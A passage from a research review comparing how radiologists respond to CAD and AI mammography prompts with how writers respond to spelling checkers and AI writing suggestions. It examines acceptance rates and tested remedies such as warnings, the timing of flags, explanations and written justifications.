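The increase in recalls was smaller in later data. Fenton, Abraham and colleagues extended the research to 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD, in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011). Recalls rose from 8.4% to 8.9% at the centres that adopted CAD, and sensitivity did not change, according to NEJM Clinician. Among about 626,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, US radiologists recalled 8.7% of women when they used CAD and 9.1% when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss false prompts, but clinics were also switching from film to digital images.

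The digital mammograms give some evidence that omission errors also occur at work. Of the 271 radiologists who read them, 107 worked both with and without CAD. Their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high when they used it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). The data do not show whether CAD had failed to mark the cancers they missed. Inexperience with the software is unlikely to explain CAD's overall lack of benefit, because excluding each radiologist's first year with it did not change the main results.

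### Alerts that contradict a radiologist

Newer software can record acceptance more directly. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used an AI-supported viewer. Radiologists first read each mammogram without marks. The viewer displayed an alert only if they judged the mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious. It then marked the suspicious area and asked them to reconsider.

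Radiologists saw alerts on 2,233 examinations and accepted them on 1,077 (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. In an earlier study of computer-aided detection (CAD), readers dismissed most of the correct prompts for cancers they had missed.

The outcomes of the 1,156 rejected alerts are still unknown. If none of the women with rejected alerts had cancer, radiologists accepted every correct alert and 43% of the false ones. If those women had cancer half as often as the women whose alerts were accepted, radiologists accepted about 65% of the correct alerts. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check the outcomes after two to three years of follow-up. They describe the study period as a learning phase, so radiologists' responses may change as they gain experience.

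The AI also tagged examinations as "normal" when it rated them clearly unsuspicious. Radiologists read these in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for untagged examinations without an alert. When at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, they found cancer in 20 of 154,891 examinations with this tag. When neither did, they found cancer in 25 of 107,164 examinations that the AI had rated the same way.

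At the second group's detection rate, radiologists would have found about 16 more cancers in the first group. This could mean the tag falsely reassured some radiologists. But the numbers are small, and the groups are not strictly comparable because radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI. The possible loss is also much smaller than the 204 cancers radiologists found after accepting an alert.

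### What a screening trial can show

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by assigning women at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

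| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more, which met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse. Sensitivity rose significantly (p = 0.031) and specificity stayed the same, so d′ rose from about 2.8 to 3.0. Early CAD had mainly made radiologists more willing to recall women, whereas AI-supported screening was better at distinguishing women with cancer from healthy women.

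The trial shows that any errors the AI caused did not outweigh its benefits in this programme. It can't show how often radiologists accepted the AI's marks, or how many unmarked cancers they missed but would have found without the AI. An overall result can combine gains and losses, as it did in the British trial of CAD.

The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from that of its risk scores. Lund University explains that these scores determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. This helped reduce the reading workload, by 44% according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Some of the benefit may have come from directing radiologists' time to the riskiest cases, which does not require them to accept any marks.

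Outcomes are even harder to interpret without random assignment. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged after the lung-scan AI arrived, but the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic, so this rise is weak evidence about the AI or how radiologists used it.

### Records of spelling aids in use

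In an early field test, Ivor Durham, David Lamb and James Saxe of Carnegie Mellon University recorded how people responded to a spelling corrector while they worked. *A Possible Alternative to Min-Matching for System Define Keywords and Aliases* (Clark, 1985) reproduces their 1983 article. The three added the corrector to an email program that several hundred researchers used by typing commands such as "headers" and "delete". When the program did not recognize a word, it suggested similar valid ones and asked the user to confirm.

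Over 41 days, the program that Durham and colleagues studied processed 455,811 keywords and could not uniquely identify 2,527 of them. When the corrector offered at least one correction, users accepted one 66% of the time. To protect privacy, the program did not record whole commands, so the researchers could not tell how many of the rejected suggestions were right. They were reasonably confident of only ten cases in which users had rejected a correct suggestion. The acceptance rate is also hard to interpret because some users were playing with the corrector; one apparently typed 28 misspellings of "put" in a row.

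Users also influenced how the program worked. When Durham and colleagues made the corrector suggest more words for two-letter entries, many people complained that it offered too many choices, most of them unexpected. After repeated requests, the maintainers also let users switch off the extra warnings and confirmations before irreversible commands. The users who asked for this seem to have valued convenience over the extra protection, though Durham and colleagues note that it left users vulnerable if the corrector turned a typing slip into the wrong command.

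Commands are easier to correct than prose. The program had fewer than 80 main commands, and a user would often see at once if it carried out the wrong one. A wrong word in a letter can remain until someone else notices it.

In *Can a 'pedagogical' spellchecker improve spelling accuracy in L2 Spanish?*, Blazquez-Carretero and Woore (2021) had 107 adult learners of Spanish as a foreign language complete a short Spanish transcription task on five consecutive days. One group used a checker designed for learners, another used Microsoft Word's, and a third had no feedback. The group with the learners' checker improved most. Word's checker also reduced errors, but the reduction was in spellings that it did not correct automatically.

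This suggests that people can learn from flags they have to deal with themselves. If so, a writer's remaining errors will change over time, and so will the share of the checker's flags that are worth accepting. But Blazquez-Carretero and Woore measured learning, not acceptance, and five days is too short to reveal long-term habits.

These two studies have no finding for writers comparable to the fall from 30% to 12% among radiologists. They don't show whether people who have used a checker for a year accept more of its false flags or look less carefully for the errors it misses. The students who corrected Galletta's business letter may have used Word for years, but a single session can't show how that affected them. Answering these questions would require records of the same writers over months and a corrected version of each text to show which suggestions were right.

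## Whether the same remedies work for writers and doctors

If the same mechanism leads writers and radiologists into error, a remedy that works for one group should work for the other. No known study has tried one remedy in both tasks, so the comparison must rely on separate experiments. Success in both tasks would be better evidence of a shared mechanism than failure in both, which would show little because remedies fail for many reasons. The evidence would be stronger if the remedy reduced the same kind of error each time. Besides adjusting the alerting threshold, researchers have tried warnings, changes to when flags appear, explanations, and holding people accountable for their decisions.

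### Warnings about the aid

The makers of early CAD anticipated omission errors. In a manual for its ImageChecker system, R2 Technology notes that the device leaves some lesions unmarked, and that a user "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" because the device did not mark it. Galletta and colleagues also raised the idea of a warning label for spelling checkers.

A warning label like R2's is meant for readers who have noticed something and are tempted to ignore it. It does not help readers who never look at areas CAD has not marked, or who dismiss a faint shadow on first reading because they know CAD prompts will follow. Hartswood's group also observed some readers who took a missing prompt as evidence against recalling the patient, despite the warning.

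Psychologists at the University of Warwick tested a mild and a strong warning in three experiments, each with 40 people without medical training. The task was much the same as in the 2017 experiments by Kunar and colleagues, in which a red box imitated a CAD prompt and was sometimes missing or in the wrong place. In each experiment, half the participants read a message about the benefits of CAD and half one about its drawbacks.

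In the first experiment, the message about the boxes' drawbacks mentioned only that they were likely to make people miss a cancer if used incorrectly. It had no detectable effect on misses or false alarms. The second experiment used a much blunter message, which stated that people rely on the boxes and fail to search properly, that the boxes are often wrong, and that participants should ignore them. People who read it missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place (p = 0.04) and reported fewer cancers on healthy images with a box (p = 0.03). They did not miss significantly more of the correctly boxed cancers.

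But the strong warning made no significant difference when a cancer had no box at all, the situation R2's label covers. The third experiment repeated the strong warning with cancers in 10% of the images instead of half. False alarms fell again, but misses did not. Warned participants had become less willing to report a cancer in general, which helps explain both results, though they also told cancers from healthy tissue somewhat better.

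The comparison may overstate the effect of the strong warning, because no group worked without a message. The other half of the participants had read that the boxes were accurate and that they should use them, and some of the difference may have arisen because this made them rely on the boxes more. The warning also does not seem to have made people search longer. In the second experiment, participants who read it took an average of 1.6 seconds per image, compared with 1.7 for the others.

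Warnings had no measurable effect on radiologists in a pilot study. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, asked 92 radiologists to choose a BI-RADS category for each breast in 15 mammography examinations. A supposed AI offered suggestions, which were wrong for eight of the 30 breasts. Before starting, some radiologists watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both, while others watched nothing. Errors did not differ significantly among these groups. Overall, radiologists chose the right category for 78% of breasts when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong. The study divided the 92 radiologists into seven groups, three of them for a separate test of explanations, so it could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit from the warnings.

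The closest evidence from writing also concerns a mild notice. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec gave university students AI suggestions for revising a short proposal, half of them deliberately flawed. All the students saw an on-screen note that AI content can include mistakes. Those who only had to accept or reject each suggestion still accepted 65% of the flawed ones. Because every student saw the note, the experiment can't show whether it helped a little. Nobody appears to have told writers to ignore an aid, as the Warwick researchers told their volunteers, and then counted the errors, though it would be odd for a product in either field to carry that instruction.

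### When and how the flags appear

Early CAD also had a safeguard in its procedure. In announcing its approval of the ImageChecker, the FDA (1998) said the system highlights suspicious areas after the radiologist's initial evaluation. A writer can do much the same by turning off the underlines, proofreading the draft and then pressing F7 to run the spelling checker, but no known experiment compares this with checking during typing.

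The Warwick group compared ways of showing the boxes in two earlier experiments, published in 2022, with 20 untrained volunteers in each. Participants searched 1,000 mammograms under each of two arrangements, and one in ten images contained a cancer. In the first experiment, one arrangement showed the boxes from the start, and the other let participants choose whether to see them after giving an answer. With the boxes on request, participants missed more cancers (32%, compared with 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17%, compared with 30%). They did not request the boxes significantly more often when an image contained a cancer. They requested them on only 34% of the images overall, which limited how much the boxes could help or mislead them.

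In the second experiment, participants always saw the boxes after giving a first answer, which they could then change. They missed 21% of cancers this way, compared with 29% when the boxes were there from the start, with no significant increase in false alarms. But when the box was on the cancer, they missed 11% instead of 6%, perhaps because they stuck to their first answer.

The improvement came from images with the box in the wrong place, and some of it may not be real. Participants did not have to point to the cancer, so someone who saw nothing at first and changed the answer to "cancer" after noticing a false box counted as correct. Second answers took half a second on average, which is hardly long enough to search the image again. As with the strong warning, the new arrangement made no significant difference to cancers without a box.

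Professionals who form their own opinion first seem to agree with an aid a little less, whether it is right or wrong. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output at once, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The difference is statistically significant only by the study's lenient standard (p = 0.07). Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the extra step did not noticeably slow them down.

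The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answers rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 provisional answers, and those 70 were about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. They also rated the AI as less useful. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists (94% of its answers were correct, compared with 90–91% of theirs), so relying on it less may not have been an improvement.

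Fogliato and colleagues also report accuracy separately for findings on which experts seldom disagree.

| Share of correct answers | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Taken at face value, these figures show that judging before seeing the AI's suggestion raises accuracy by four percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right. It would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. The differences could be due to chance, so the exact break-even point means little. But a delay that makes people slightly more resistant to all advice will do harm when most of the advice is good. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists followed wrong suggestions almost as often after making their own assessment, which gives even less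 reason to expect much benefit from judging first.

The order of advice mattered less for critical findings. For flagged findings that did not need urgent care, 76% of answers agreed with the AI when its advice came first and 65% when it came second. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The veterinary radiologists may have examined the dangerous findings carefully regardless of what the AI advised. If so, experiments with low stakes, including most of those on writing, could exaggerate how much the order of advice matters in a clinic.

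Writers describe an influence similar to that of early advice. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece about social media with an AI that suggested the next words whenever they paused for about two seconds. The researchers replayed each session and asked what the writer had been thinking. Many had stopped planning their own sentence to read the AI's, and kept the AI's version if they broadly agreed with it. "For me, suggestions are more like a default," one said. Two said that after a few good suggestions they began accepting them without reading to the end.

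Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, 462 of them without AI. The AI supplied about 31% of the text in an average assisted essay, but writers finished only about 7.5% sooner (in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269), probably because reading suggestions took time. They wrote more about the topics the AI raised, even in the sentences they composed themselves. Some interviewees rejected a suggestion and then wrote a reply to it.

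The idea of a default comes from interviews with writers, and nobody in the study received suggestions only on request. Opinions about social media also differ from spelling errors, because a writer who adopts the AI's argument has not necessarily made a mistake. In both the interviews and the veterinary results, advice seems to have more influence before people have settled on an answer, but the interviews can't establish that the same thing happens in both tasks.

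Making people decide on suggestions one at a time, instead of all at once, did not help by itself. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, 20 of 62 students accepted every suggestion when the screen offered a single choice to accept all, some or none. When students had to accept or reject each of the eight suggestions separately, 20 of 65 accepted them all.

### Explaining the advice

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also tested whether explanations protect radiologists from wrong advice. One group saw only the suggested category. A second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open a heatmap and a chart of how features such as a mass's shape and margin supposedly contributed to the suggestion. The three groups made about the same number of errors. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of cases where they had one, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%, so the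 chart had little chance to help.

A senior radiologist drew these heatmaps by hand instead of using output from a real AI. The heatmaps in Pesapane's experiment seemed to help more, possibly because they clashed with the altered suggestions. An explanation can help people spot a bad suggestion if the two don't match, but not if it looks as convincing as the explanation for a good suggestion.

A box around the suspicious area is a simpler form of explanation. Researchers in Rhode Island had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. In three of the sessions, a pretend AI labelled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal", and it was wrong on 12 of them. The researchers told the radiologists that the hospital file would keep the AI's results from two of these sessions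 but not the third. They excluded one radiologist who had realised the story was untrue. The table shows the errors of the remaining five on the X-rays that the AI got wrong.

| Session | Cancers missed (4 X-rays the AI called normal) | Needless follow-up (8 X-rays the AI called abnormal) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
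| AI result kept on file, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

When the result was kept on file, adding a box reduced the share of missed cancers from 33% to about 21% (p = 0.04). This is puzzling because the AI drew boxes only on X-rays it called abnormal, so none of these four cancers had one. The researchers suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort and left them more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the X-rays for the fourth time. Five radiologists read the four X-rays, making 20 decisions in total, so the improvement amounts to two or three decisions.

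For writers, researchers have tested explanations of how the aid works in general. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools write a cover letter in about 20 minutes. When participants pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue. The researchers made it put a grammar or spelling error into two of every five suggestions. Half the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the language model produced its suggestions and how the software filtered them.

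People who watched the longer video accepted more faulty suggestions per word and handed in letters with more errors, according to the grammar checker Grammarly, although Rismani and colleagues had expected the video to make them better at catching errors. These viewers also found the assistant easier to use. The researchers suspect that understanding the system gave people too much confidence in it. Participants in both groups had noticed that some suggestions contained errors.

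This finding needs confirmation. The count of faulty suggestions was exploratory, and the share of accepted suggestions that contained errors did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08). In a pilot with eight people, the difference was reversed, with errors in 22% of the suggestions accepted after the short video and 11% after the long one. Native English speakers made up two-thirds of the group that watched the short video but 42% of the group that watched the long one, which could have affected the number of errors in the letters. However, language background did not significantly predict who accepted faulty suggestions.

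The letters show that offering suggestions only on request is not enough to prevent commission errors. They also do not support the hope that explaining an aid more fully makes its users more careful. In the photograph experiment by Kovach and colleagues, details of the AI's training and accuracy likewise did not change how people combined its advice with their own opinion. Knowing how an aid works in general does not let a writer identify which of five sentences contains the mistake, or a radiologist identify which mark is false.

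### Records and written reasons

The Rhode Island experiment also tested whether keeping a record of the AI's advice changes how people respond to it. Radiologists who believed the AI's results would be kept on file recommended needless follow-up for 86% of the healthy patients whom the AI had called abnormal, compared with 80.5% when they believed the results would not be saved (p = 0.03). They also missed fewer cancers when they believed the results would not be saved, about 27% compared with 33%, but that difference was not significant.

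When the AI's result is saved, others can see that a radiologist overruled it, and the researchers assume that agreeing then looks safer. This effect is small compared with the harm done by the wrong advice itself. Needless follow-up rose by about 35 percentage points when the AI was wrong and its result was kept on file, and deleting the result reduced that increase by less than six points. The radiologists also knew that this was research and that no patient could sue them, so the pressure in a hospital might be greater. But if hospitals deleted the results, they would lose the records that made the five-year study of lung scans possible.

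Tao's team tried another form of accountability in a university data science course, requiring some students to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion. Students first spent about 12 minutes drafting a proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then generated eight suggestions for each draft. Four of these were flawed, containing an invented theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty interpretation of possible results, and an unsuitable structure. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, 64 had to write a short justification for each decision and 65 did not.

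| | No justification | Written justification |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who had to justify their decisions accepted far fewer flawed suggestions without rejecting more of the sound ones. Based on the acceptance rates, they became much better at telling good suggestions from bad (d′ rose from about 0.5 to 1.3) and only slightly more reluctant to accept suggestions in general (c rose from about −0.6 to −0.4). The veterinary radiologists did not improve comparably when they made a first judgment without the AI.

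The main drawback was the extra time. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was about five minutes with justifications and two minutes without, or roughly 22 extra seconds per suggestion. Many of the justifications were also weak. Some students accepted a flawed suggestion because it was "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same few words. The benefit may have come partly from slowing students down.

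Radiologists might gain less than students from having to write down their reasons. Students could often detect a flaw by reading the suggestion properly, and most of those who rejected the faulty interpretation of results correctly explained what was wrong with it. Those who accepted flawed suggestions had not used what they knew, which is also the most likely explanation for "please fined attached" in Galletta's letter. A radiologist who can't decide what a shadow is may have nothing to write except that the AI marked it. Written reasons should therefore help most with false marks on tissue that the radiologist would recognize as healthy after a second look.

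The time required would also limit where people could use such a rule. Justifying the 28 flags in the earlier 1,000-word example, at 22 seconds each, would add about ten minutes, and most writers would probably turn the checker off. The German screening software contradicted radiologists on only 2,233 of more than 260,000 examinations, so writing a reason for each of those decisions would have taken about 14 hours. Preventing omission errors this way would take more time, because people would have to justify leaving unflagged items alone. The German radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, and writing a reason for each would have more than doubled that.
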